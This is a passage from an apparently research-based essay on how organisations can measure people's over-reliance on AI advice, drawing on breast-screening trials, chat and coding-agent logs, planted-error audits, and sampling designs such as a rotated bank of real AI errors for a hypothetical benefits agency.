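| Conceptual | Only a label | Usually controlled | Self-driving cars in hypothetical dilemmas |
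| Stylised | Built for research | Controlled | Dell'Acqua's recruitment algorithms |
| Quasi-natural | Exists outside the study | Controlled | GPT-4o as a fact-checker |
| Natural | Exists outside the study | Normal use | Customer-support assistant |

Alekseev and Strobel do not rank the types of experiment. Results from natural experiments apply directly to the organisation that runs them, but these experiments are hard to repeat, and researchers have little control over the AI. Dell'Acqua's experiment counts as stylised because the algorithms came from a research study, even though he hired professional recruiters to do familiar work.

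The taxonomy classifies the AI and the setting, but not the items. Under it, the first film study by Marcoccia and colleagues is quasi-natural because participants consulted a live commercial-style model, even though nearly every answer they got was wrong.

### Breast-screening trials in routine care

In a trial that enrolls every patient who comes in, disease and AI errors occur at their ordinary rates. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support.

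| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial rules out a large increase in interval cancers. The higher sensitivity is better evidence of a benefit. It is also evidence of the net effect in real screening, which an enriched set cannot measure.

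The trial provides much less evidence about how radiologists treated the AI's mistakes. One reason is that the AI was used both to assign each scan to one or two radiologists and to mark suspicious areas for them. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of both uses, which together also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

An interval cancer may follow a screening in which the radiologist accepted bad advice from the AI, dismissed a tumour the AI had marked, or had nothing to see. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%). If that share held in MASAI, about 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group would have been visible at screening, or roughly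 one for every 2,000 women. Radiologists would have missed some of these without AI too, but we can't tell which because each woman was screened only one way.

#### Alerts that radiologists accepted and rejected

The German study PRAIM gives a closer view of individual decisions because its software recorded them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. When a radiologist using the AI software judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again.

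Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Of the accepted alerts, 204 led to a cancer diagnosis and 873 did not. Researchers can't calculate an over-reliance rate without knowing how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also false. If all of them were, radiologists accepted 873 of 2,029 false alerts, or 43%. If 100 of the rejected alerts were cancers, the over-reliance rate would rise to 45% and the under-reliance rate would rise from zero to 33%. Eisemann and colleagues expect to learn more from two to three years of follow-up.

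Even accepting the 873 false alerts was not clearly a mistake, because each case then went to a conference of radiologists, who could still decide that the woman needed no further tests. Accepting the alerts looks like good judgment, since about 19% of accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 5% of all cases that reached a conference.

The AI also tagged more than half of the scans as normal. Radiologists in the AI group still found 20 cancers among these scans, but the study does not show how many they missed because the tag reassured them. Follow-up records can provide that number only if they are complete. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers randomly selected 25,000 women from each participating UK screening service, then found that local databases could omit interval cancers. These omissions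 would have made some of the AI's misses look like correct all-clears, so the researchers added known cases until each service matched its reported rate.

The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun for EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women in the UK. The trial's size will make the estimate of the net effect more precise, but will not by itself show which errors radiologists accepted because of the AI.

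### What conversation and coding logs show

Logs of deployed assistants contain questions that people chose to ask and answers that the AI gave them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. A language model labelled each reply as checking the answer if the user asked for a source, challenging it if the user disputed it, and accepting it if the user carried on without doing either.

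Of the 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged it. Most of the answers accepted in the other 71.3% may have been right, so that figure is not an over-reliance rate. These users also may not all have believed what they read. The logs do not record clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so someone who verified an answer and carried on would count as accepting it. Someone who spotted an error and closed the window would not appear, because the researchers included only answers that got a reply.

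Coding logs have an advantage here, because they can show what people did with the AI's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) links almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents to the code that the developers finally saved to their projects. Only 59.4% of the agents' code survived to that point. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

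Survival is still an ambiguous measure. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that the rate may have been higher because the agent's work was better or because users looked at it less closely.

The researchers also ran an automatic security scanner on the saved code and found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the sessions that agents dominated as in the shared ones. This fits the second explanation slightly better than the first, but the scanner detects only some kinds of fault, and the projects developers hand over entirely to agents may differ in kind from those they share with them.

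A large log is also not necessarily a natural sample. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users (2026)* analyses 20,574 sessions, all from developers who put their histories in public projects or opted in to sharing them. Of these sessions, 5,785 come from SWE-chat itself. Developers who work on private company code are missing, and no known rule relates their sessions to the ones in the log.

Leaving failed sessions out of a dataset can distort results as much as leaving out people. A language model rated the success of the SWE-chat sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and each deserved a zero.

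### Why checked answers are not typical

The answers that users checked can help show how often a deployed AI is wrong, but they are not a random sample. *Verification Without Distrust (2026)* reports a survey in which 68.0% of people said they always verify factual content, 51.6% numbers and 36.6% creative ideas. People's behavior may also differ from what they report. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References (2026)* describes a user study in which participants hovered over or clicked on a chatbot's references less than 25% of the time on every platform, though they could have checked answers in other ways.

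Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Users check the 200 that look most doubtful, which include 60 of the errors, and catch all 60. They accept the other 800 answers, including 40 errors.

| | Checked answers | Unchecked answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| AI error rate | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Over-reliance rate | 0% | 100% | 40% |

An organisation that established the truth only for checked answers would wrongly conclude that the AI errs three times as often as it does and that users catch every mistake. Nothing in the log would show that these conclusions were wrong, because the missing errors are in the unchecked answers. Someone has to take a random sample of those answers and find out whether they were right.

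### Why consulted questions are not typical either

Most reliance experiments show participants AI advice on every item. People who use a chatbot at work choose when to ask it, and its accuracy on the questions they ask can differ greatly from its accuracy on all the questions they face.

Two hypothetical employees each deal with 1,000 questions, 800 routine and 200 hard. The AI gets 95% of the routine questions right and 60% of the hard ones. One employee asks it mainly when their own knowledge runs out, while the other uses it mainly to save time on routine work.

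| | All questions | Consulted for help | Consulted to save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| Hard questions | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| AI accuracy | 88% | 72% | 93% |

The AI is the same in each column. The employee who wants help gets wrong advice on 28% of the questions they ask, more than twice the 12% expected from a random sample of all their work. These errors may also be harder to catch, because the employee asked about things they did not know. The employee who wants to save time sees few errors and could probably have caught most of them if they were still paying attention.

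Which questions to sample depends on what the researcher wants to know. To estimate how often users accept wrong advice in practice, the researcher should sample from the questions on which the employee consulted the chatbot. Measuring the net effect of access requires sampling from all 1,000 questions, including those on which the employee never opened the chatbot. If the organisation later makes advice appear automatically, employees will see it on every question, and an over-reliance rate measured before the change may no longer apply.

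PRAIM shows how badly this kind of choice can distort a comparison. Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI software, and they could see in their worklist which scans the AI had tagged as normal. Some read the normal-tagged scans in the AI software and switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had better tools for suspicious cases. The scans they read with AI were therefore not comparable with the others.

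Eisemann and colleagues had to replace the simpler analysis they had planned. They instead gave more weight to scans that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, based on who read them and how the AI had tagged them.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
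| Recalls per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

Adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in cancer detection and turned a clear rise in recalls into a small fall that could be due to chance. The researchers tested their method in simulations and got similar results from several alternatives, so the adjusted figures are much more credible than the raw ones. They still depend on the researchers having identified everything that influenced radiologists' choices. MASAI does not need this assumption because women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support.

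### Inserting known errors into live work

Organisations can plant errors themselves so that they know the correct answer. Airport security has long done this through threat image projection. Software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. Real bombs are so rare that an airport would otherwise have almost no data on whether its staff could find one.

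An AI audit would work in much the same way. Workers would occasionally receive, among their ordinary cases, one with advice that the organisation knows to be wrong. This would measure the over-reliance rate at the usual pace of work, with the usual distractions and after months of mostly good advice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did something similar in medicine when they slipped test mammograms into a screening service's workload, but they tested the radiologists' own detection, not their response to AI.

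Auditors should draw the planted errors at random from mistakes the AI has actually made. Errors they write themselves would have the same weakness as simulated advice. Past mistakes are also a biased sample, because an organisation knows only about the ones that somebody noticed.

#### Costs

An audit needs about 96 planted errors to estimate an over-reliance rate near 50% to within ten percentage points either way. If one in every 200 cases contains a planted error, that means about 19,000 cases, which is feasible for a large department but not for one person. Workers also spend time on every test case, and real customers or patients may have to wait.

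Planting errors also raises the error rate that people experience. If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, one planted error in every 200 cases hardly matters. If it is wrong on one case in 1,000, the same schedule makes errors about six times as common, and workers may become more alert. The method therefore distorts behaviour most when errors are rarest, which is also when an organisation most needs it. Planting fewer errors reduces the distortion but makes the audit take longer.

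#### Ethical limits

An airport screener who misses a fake weapon projected onto an X-ray image puts no passenger in danger, but a doctor who accepts a planted wrong dose for a real patient could kill someone. Auditors should therefore use past or fictitious cases and make sure that no decision on them can take effect. Altering the advice on a live case and hoping to intervene in time would be very hard to justify. This requirement rules out audits in settings where workers would recognise an invented case, such as a ward where they know every patient.

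Staff should know that audits take place, even if they do not know which cases are tests. Telling them probably makes them more careful, so the measured rate may be too low for a workplace without audits. An organisation that intends to keep auditing can accept this, since extra care is one of its aims.

Secret audits would avoid that effect but could do lasting damage if staff found out. People who know their employer has given them false advice may start to reject correct advice, and a worker who finds a real error may assume it is another test and not report it. Staff will also have good reason to resist audits if managers use the results to punish individuals, particularly when each person has seen only a few planted errors and their score is mostly luck.

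## How to sample items for an evaluation that informs deployment

Organisations can plant errors in live work only once staff are using an AI. Before then, they can run an experiment on past cases. Suppose a national benefits agency is considering an AI assistant for its caseworkers. On each application for housing support, the assistant would display "qualifies" or "does not qualify", and the caseworker would decide. The assistant is right 95% of the time, and the agency handles 200,000 applications a year. All figures for this agency are invented.

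### State the decision

The decision determines what the evaluation must measure. If the agency is choosing whether to introduce the assistant, it needs to measure the assistant's net effect on accuracy. If it plans to count on caseworkers to catch the assistant's mistakes, it needs to measure the over-reliance rate. It should also write down in advance which results would change its mind, such as a gain too small to cover the cost.

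A third option is to let the AI decide alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that a combined workflow is worth keeping only if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. In all six clinical settings they reanalysed, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, the combination beat both. If an organisation has legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge regardless of accuracy, the comparison that matters is with people alone.

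### Define the target population

A definition of the target population should specify the users, tasks, period and AI version. The agency might choose "all housing applications that trained caseworkers decided last year, with answers from version 3 of the assistant". This definition excludes trainees, applications for other benefits and any later version of the assistant.

The version of an AI system includes its settings, such as its alert threshold. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies of AI in breast screening, pooled error rates for one product at different alert thresholds. The false-alarm figure fell from 72% at a low threshold to 11% at a high one. Radiologists tested at one threshold would therefore see a very different mix of errors than they would at another.

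The agency's assistant would show an answer on every application. If caseworkers had to open the assistant themselves, the agency would also have to choose whether to sample from all applications or only from those on which caseworkers consulted it. This choice would matter because people do not ask for advice at random.

The agency must also decide whether its result is about the items in the test or about the wider population of items. An evaluation that informs deployment is nearly always about the wider population. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, draws this distinction for tests of AI models. Benchmark accuracy is a model's score on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is the score it would get across all similar questions. Generalised accuracy is less certain because a different set of questions would have given a different score. Two models can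 therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

### List the cases and draw from the list

The agency needs a list of every application in the target population. It then draws a probability sample from the list, meaning that each application has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If it draws 1,200 of the 200,000 applications with equal probability, each has a 0.6% chance.

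Collecting cases that someone complained about or flagged is easier, but nobody knows the chance that a given case ended up in such a collection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the effect of uneven sampling on chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response, so they knew the true average rating. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, and analysed the samples as if they were random. The estimates were too low. Larger samples did not correct this and narrowed the stated margins of error, so the margins contained the true value far less often than they should have.

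When work leaves no log to sample from, an evaluator can prompt staff at random times and record the case they are working on, much as Hogarth did when he messaged people about their decisions.

### Establish the correct answers

The agency now has to find out which of the assistant's 1,200 answers are wrong. At 95% accuracy, about 60 should be. Graders should judge each application without seeing the assistant's answer, or they may over-rely on it themselves.

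Even careful graders can distort the over-reliance rate. Suppose they are wrong on 2% of applications, independently of the assistant. They would mark about 23 of the assistant's 1,140 correct answers as errors, along with about 59 of its 60 real errors. More than a quarter of the apparent errors would then be correct answers that caseworkers were right to accept.

A second grader should therefore check every apparent error and a random sample of the cases on which the first grader and the assistant agreed, because they will sometimes make the same mistake. The breast-screening review found that measured error rates varied with how complete the follow-up records were, as well as with the software version.

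Another AI can help with the grading. Kawano and colleagues describe a method called prediction-powered inference, in which an automatic judge grades every case and people grade a random sample:

Estimated accuracy = judge's average over all cases + average of (human grade − judge's grade) in the sample

If an automatic judge marks 97% of all 200,000 answers correct, that figure can be corrected using a sample that people also graded. If the judge marks 97% of the sample correct and people mark 95%, the estimate is 97 − 2 = 95%. The correction removes the judge's systematic error, and a good judge makes the estimate more precise than the human grades alone would. This works for estimating the assistant's accuracy, but using the judge to find errors to show caseworkers is riskier, because the errors it misses may be the ones that people miss too.

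### Measure unaided accuracy

The agency also needs to know how well caseworkers do on the same applications without the assistant, both where it is right and where it is wrong. The simplest way is to randomly assign caseworkers to two groups that review the same applications, one with the assistant's answers and one without. Asking everyone for an answer before they see the advice would remove the need for a second group, but it would test a way of working that the agency does not plan to use.

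Expert time may be too expensive to have every case repeated. Khosravi and Huo consider an organisation that already uses a combined human-AI workflow and can afford to have only some cases repeated by a person alone or by the AI alone. They assign each case a probability of each kind of repeat, record it, and use these probabilities to select cases at random. A repeated case that had a 20% chance of selection represents five such cases, so its result gets a weight of five.

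The formula makes cases more likely to be selected when their unaided outcome is hard to predict and less likely when they are expensive to repeat. The chance of selection varies with the square root of each factor, so a case that costs four times as much to repeat is half as likely to be selected, other things being equal. More of the budget also goes to whichever comparison is harder to settle. The method requires a small pilot that puts every case through all three arrangements, and it can do worse than older methods when the two comparisons are about equally hard.

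### Why 40 random items are not enough

Suppose each caseworker has time to judge 40 applications and the AI is 95% accurate. A random set of 40 contains two AI errors on average, but 13% of sets (0.95⁴⁰) contain none and 27% contain just one. If every caseworker judged the same random set, the agency would have a 40% chance of measuring over-reliance on one error or none.

Longer sets are impractical. A caseworker would have to judge 1,200 applications to encounter 60 errors, which would take 20 hours at one minute per application.

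Many researchers preset a lower accuracy instead. One experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used ten hard law school admission questions, picked so that the model was right on six and wrong on four.

### Oversampling errors and weighting them back

If researchers know how much they have oversampled errors, they can correct the averages. Suppose the agency gives each caseworker 20 applications with right advice and 20 with wrong advice. The weight for each kind of item is its share in the target population divided by its share in the test:

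- Right advice: 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9
- Wrong advice: 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1

Suppose caseworkers correctly answer 90% of the right-advice items and 30% of the wrong-advice items. Their raw score is 60%. Their weighted score is (20 × 1.9 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.3) / 40, or 87%, the score the same behaviour would produce at the assistant's ordinary accuracy.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that a weighted average of this kind is correct on average however researchers group the cases and however many they draw from each group, as long as they draw at random within each group and take at least one case from each. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) uses the same principle to test money-laundering detection with less data. It keeps every illicit transaction and samples two, four or eight times as many legitimate ones.

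The over-reliance rate uses only items where the AI's advice is wrong, so it needs no such correction if those items are a random sample of the AI's real errors. Oversampling errors makes this rate more precise, but it makes the estimate of overall accuracy less precise because 20 items now represent 95% of the agency's work.

Weighting can also reduce the number of answers the agency has to grade. Suppose the assistant marks 20% of its answers as uncertain, and these include 80% of its errors. The agency could grade 275 uncertain answers and 400 confident ones, for a total of 675 instead of 1,200, and expect to find 55 errors in the first group and five in the second. Each confident error would then need a weight of 2.4, and each uncertain one a weight of 0.87. The reduction in grading is probably not worth it here, because a fifth of the over-reliance rate would depend on only five cases,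 and caseworkers are most likely to accept confident errors.

#### What weights cannot correct

Weighting the answers cannot show what people would have said if the AI had been wrong less often, because a weight only changes how much each answer counts.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how the failures people see affect their reliance on an AI tool. Its 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who expected the tool to succeed as often as they had just seen would have bid 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Participants therefore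 adjusted their bids after only ten examples, but by less than the evidence warranted.

Errors may also put people on guard for a short time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and on two others the code visibly failed them. People fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, and people were no more likely to fix hidden defects that came at any point after a visible failure than those that came before one. If the pattern is real, a test with many errors keeps people more alert than they would usually be at work.

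Research on older automation suggests the same thing. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Suppose caseworkers accept 70% of the AI's wrong recommendations when half of its recommendations are wrong, but would accept 85% if errors were as rare as they are in practice. They would also reject correct advice less often, which would raise their accuracy on items with correct advice from 90% to 94%. Their overall accuracy at work would be 90%, so the weighted estimate of 87% is only three points too low. But the estimated over-reliance rate is 15 points too low, and reweighting the items would not correct it.

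Practice items can have a similar effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy, without AI advice. In every group, 20% of the test images were cancerous. The researchers mixed in other images on which people got feedback, and either 20% or 50% of these were cancerous. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous. Training participants on examples with many AI errors may likewise make them warier throughout an evaluation, even if the test items are realistic.

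### Rotating a bank of real errors

The agency can keep errors rare for each caseworker and still collect many judgments of wrong advice by giving different caseworkers different errors. It already has 1,200 graded applications, and the advice was wrong on 60 of them. It randomly divides these applications among 30 caseworkers, so that each gets 38 with correct advice and two with wrong advice, in random order. It then makes a new random division for another 30 caseworkers, and continues until 300 have taken part.

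| | Per caseworker | In total |
|---|---|---|
| Applications judged | 40 | 12,000 |
| With wrong advice | 2 | 600 |
| Different errors | 2 | 60 |
| Judgments of each error | – | 10 |

Every caseworker sees an AI that is 95% accurate, and all of its errors are real. The results don't need to be weighted for the error rate, because the test has the same share of errors as the target population. A random draw will rarely contain exactly 60 errors, so a few caseworkers may see one or three instead of two. The agency should not tell caseworkers how many errors to expect, and it should make sure that none of them gets an application they originally decided.

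Each caseworker sees two of the assistant's errors, so an individual's over-reliance rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%. The test can therefore measure how the group behaves but can't identify who needs training. The session is also short, so it helps to recruit people who have already used the assistant for some time.

Researchers in other fields already give each person part of a larger set. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant faced ten tasks drawn at random from 30. The researchers had taken nearly all of an earlier study's tasks, so they could not pick the ones most likely to produce the effect they were looking for. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* recommends a similar approach for studies in which people rate pictures or sounds, because detecting small effects may take more than 100 items and rating them all tires people.

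### Items are a sample too

Sampling people but not situations, a habit Brunswik criticised, also makes margins of error too narrow. In *We need to think more about how we conduct research* (2022), Gigerenzer suspects that the habit began for administrative rather than scientific reasons.

Success rates can differ a great deal between items. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed the hidden defect 8% of the time on one task and 75% on another. Some of this gap is chance, because only about 12 people encountered each defect, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be all chance.

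A model with random effects treats both the people and the items in a study as draws from larger populations. In a simple version, person *i*'s response to wrong advice on item *j* is

*y*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *p*ᵢ + *t*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y* is 1 if the person accepts the advice and 0 if not, and *m* is the average over-reliance rate. The term *p* is how far this person tends to be above or below the average, *t* is the same for this item, and *e* is everything else. With *P* people, *T* items and *N* responses, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is roughly

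√(σₚ²/*P* + σₜ²/*T* + σₑ²/*N*)

where each σ is the standard deviation of one term. Adding people shrinks the first and last parts but leaves the middle one as it was. If acceptance rates vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.25, six items contribute 0.25/√6, or 0.10, to the standard error, however many people take part. Sixty items contribute 0.03.

The table compares three designs, assuming an average over-reliance rate of 60% and a standard deviation of 0.20 between people.

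| People | Errors each person sees | Different errors | Judgments of wrong advice | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 6 | 1,800 | 0.103 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 6 | 18,000 | 0.102 |
| 300 | 2 | 60 | 600 | 0.037 |

The rotated bank gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points, compared with 20 for the six-error designs, and uses far fewer judgments. Even one round of 30 caseworkers, with two errors each, would give a margin of about 13 points. Marcoccia and colleagues used only six film questions, and Shaw and Nave used only seven reasoning problems, so their experiments are much less informative about other questions than you would expect from their thousands of participants.

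For yes-or-no responses like these, statisticians normally use a version of the model called a generalised linear mixed model, which keeps predicted rates between 0 and 100%. NIST applied it to results from 22 language models and found that it often gives more precise estimates than simple averages. It also requires more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

#### Clark's argument and the limit on statistical power

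Coleman argued in 1964 that researchers should choose items so that their results generalise to other items, and Clark made the argument influential in 1973. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that psychologists often average each person's responses over all the items and then compare the averages, which treats the items as the only ones of interest. Effects specific to a few odd items then look general. They think this causes many failures to replicate published results.

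Recruiting more participants cannot always make up for having few items. In a study where only participants vary, statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, rises towards 100% as participants are added. When items vary too, power can level off far below 100%. In one area of psychology, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

Suppose 30 people can give 15 responses each. The study covers 15 items if everyone judges the same ones, 45 if three groups each judge a separate set, and 450 if every person judges different items. Each participant does the same amount of work in all three designs, and the last always has the most statistical power. But if each item gets only one response, researchers can't tell whether someone accepted an error because it was persuasive or because that person is unusually trusting. Ten judgments of each error, as in the agency's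 design, is a reasonable compromise.

The number of items matters less when a comparison uses the same items in both conditions. If the agency tests two ways of displaying the advice on the same applications, differences in difficulty cancel out, and the only variation left between items is in how much the display matters. Differences in difficulty don't cancel out when researchers compare a real AI's right advice with its wrong advice, because the two come on different items.

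A repeat of the study should use new items as well as new people. Westfall, Judd and Kenny argue this in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, and add that the repeat often needs more items than the original. Showing the same 60 errors to another 300 caseworkers would show only whether the first 300 were typical.

#### The case against random items

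In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) thinks this whole line of work has the wrong aim. Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis argue in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* that researchers should choose items to make sure an effect has the cause they think it has, rather than to make the result hold for other items. Five to ten well-chosen items can then be more than enough. Because psychologists usually choose items without a documented method, they propose Mix-and-Match, a procedure for choosing items systematically from different categories.

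They also want researchers to show the result for every item. Simonsohn reanalysed a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing when it was intentional. On average they did, but nearly half of the 20 stories showed no effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Readers may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

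Another study reported that a confident, expansive pose made no difference to whether students chose a Black partner for a task. On average, they chose these partners 23% of the time with one pose and 22% with the other. But they chose one partner 47% of the time when the partner's pose was closed and 13% when it was expansive, and about half of the partners showed a significant difference in one direction or the other.

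Simonsohn's argument, like the older objection to Brunswik, holds for experiments about causes, because adding more random items would not remove a confound that all the items share. It does not help the agency, which wants to know how often its caseworkers will accept errors on applications outside the test.

The agency should still adopt the plots. If most of the accepted errors involve out-of-date income limits, for instance, the agency can fix the assistant instead of retraining its staff. With ten judgments of each error, the observed acceptance rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.15, even if all errors were equally persuasive. The plots should show this expected spread, as Simonsohn's do, so that readers don't mistake chance variation for real differences between errors.

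### A separate set for grave failures

Suppose that on one application in 10,000, the assistant shows "does not qualify" for a family who would lose emergency accommodation that night. The random sample will probably miss this failure, but it is too serious to ignore, so the agency should test for it with a separate set of adversarial items. These can be past failures or, if none are known, realistic cases that the agency's experts write. Mix-and-Match is useful here because the aim is to cover different forms of the failure, not to estimate how common they are.

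The agency could write 20 such cases and give each caseworker one of them as a 41st application. Because it comes last, it can't make anyone warier during the main test.

The agency should keep the two scores separate, because their combined average depends on how many grave cases it wrote and doesn't describe any set of applications that caseworkers will face. If caseworkers accept 60% of the 60 ordinary errors and 90% of the 20 grave ones, the average over all 80 is 68%. With 60 grave cases instead of 20, the average would have been 75%, even if caseworkers had behaved the same way.

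The grave cases are more useful when reported as a count. One failure in 10,000 applications means 20 a year, and if caseworkers accept 90% of these errors, 18 families a year will be wrongly refused. The agency can then decide whether that is tolerable or whether every refusal of emergency accommodation needs a second check. Both the failure rate and the acceptance rate are uncertain, particularly the failure rate.

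A good score on the grave cases shows only that caseworkers catch the kinds of failure someone thought to include. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point about errors planted to test people who review AI research.

NIST separates the two kinds of test in ARIA, its programme for evaluating AI in realistic settings. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme has separate layers for checking whether a model performs as advertised, testing it with adversarial use, and observing how it behaves with people in realistic scenarios.

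### When the model changes

An update can make the error bank obsolete. Suppose version 4 of the assistant is 98% accurate. The agency can run it on the same 1,200 applications with little extra work, because it already has the correct answers. It should find about 24 errors, perhaps 15 already in the old bank and nine new.

Testing caseworkers on the old bank would mostly measure how they respond to mistakes that the assistant no longer makes. Keeping only the 15 errors it still makes would leave out the new ones. To build another bank of 60 errors, the agency would need about 3,000 graded applications, or 1,800 more than it has. Caseworkers should also see fewer errors than before, because a set of 40 applications would now contain 0.8 errors on average. Four caseworkers in five should therefore get one error and the rest none. With 300 caseworkers, that gives 240 judgments of wrong advice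 instead of 600.

Hand-picked test sets also become less useful as models improve. Some developers save money by testing a new model on a small set of questions, chosen because they predicted older models' full scores well. Kawano and colleagues cite research in which no method of choosing these questions consistently beat random selection once the new model was more accurate than the old ones.

After a minor update, the agency can temporarily rely on an estimate of the new net effect, based on the assistant's new accuracy and the old results for right and wrong advice, instead of repeating the whole study. It should test caseworkers again if the assistant makes new kinds of error, becomes much more accurate, or displays its answers differently. Suppliers may change a model without announcing it, so the agency should save and date every answer it uses in the test, and regularly run the assistant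 on a few hundred graded applications to see whether its answers have changed.

### What to report

- The decision that the evaluation serves, and the results that would change it.
- The target population: users, tasks, period, AI version and settings, and whether it covers all cases or only those on which people consulted the AI.
- The source of the list of cases, and any cases missing from it.
- Each item's chance of selection, and any weights.
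- Who established the correct answers, whether they could see the AI's answers, and how often they disagreed.
- The number of people, of different right-advice and wrong-advice items, and of judgments per item.
- The error rate that participants saw, including in practice items, and what the researchers told them about it.
- Unaided accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance rates, and the net effect, with both raw and weighted figures where they differ.
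- Margins of error that allow for variation between items as well as people, and a plot of the results for each item.
- Results for adversarial items, on their own.
- The date of the test, and the changes to the AI or the work that would require a new one.
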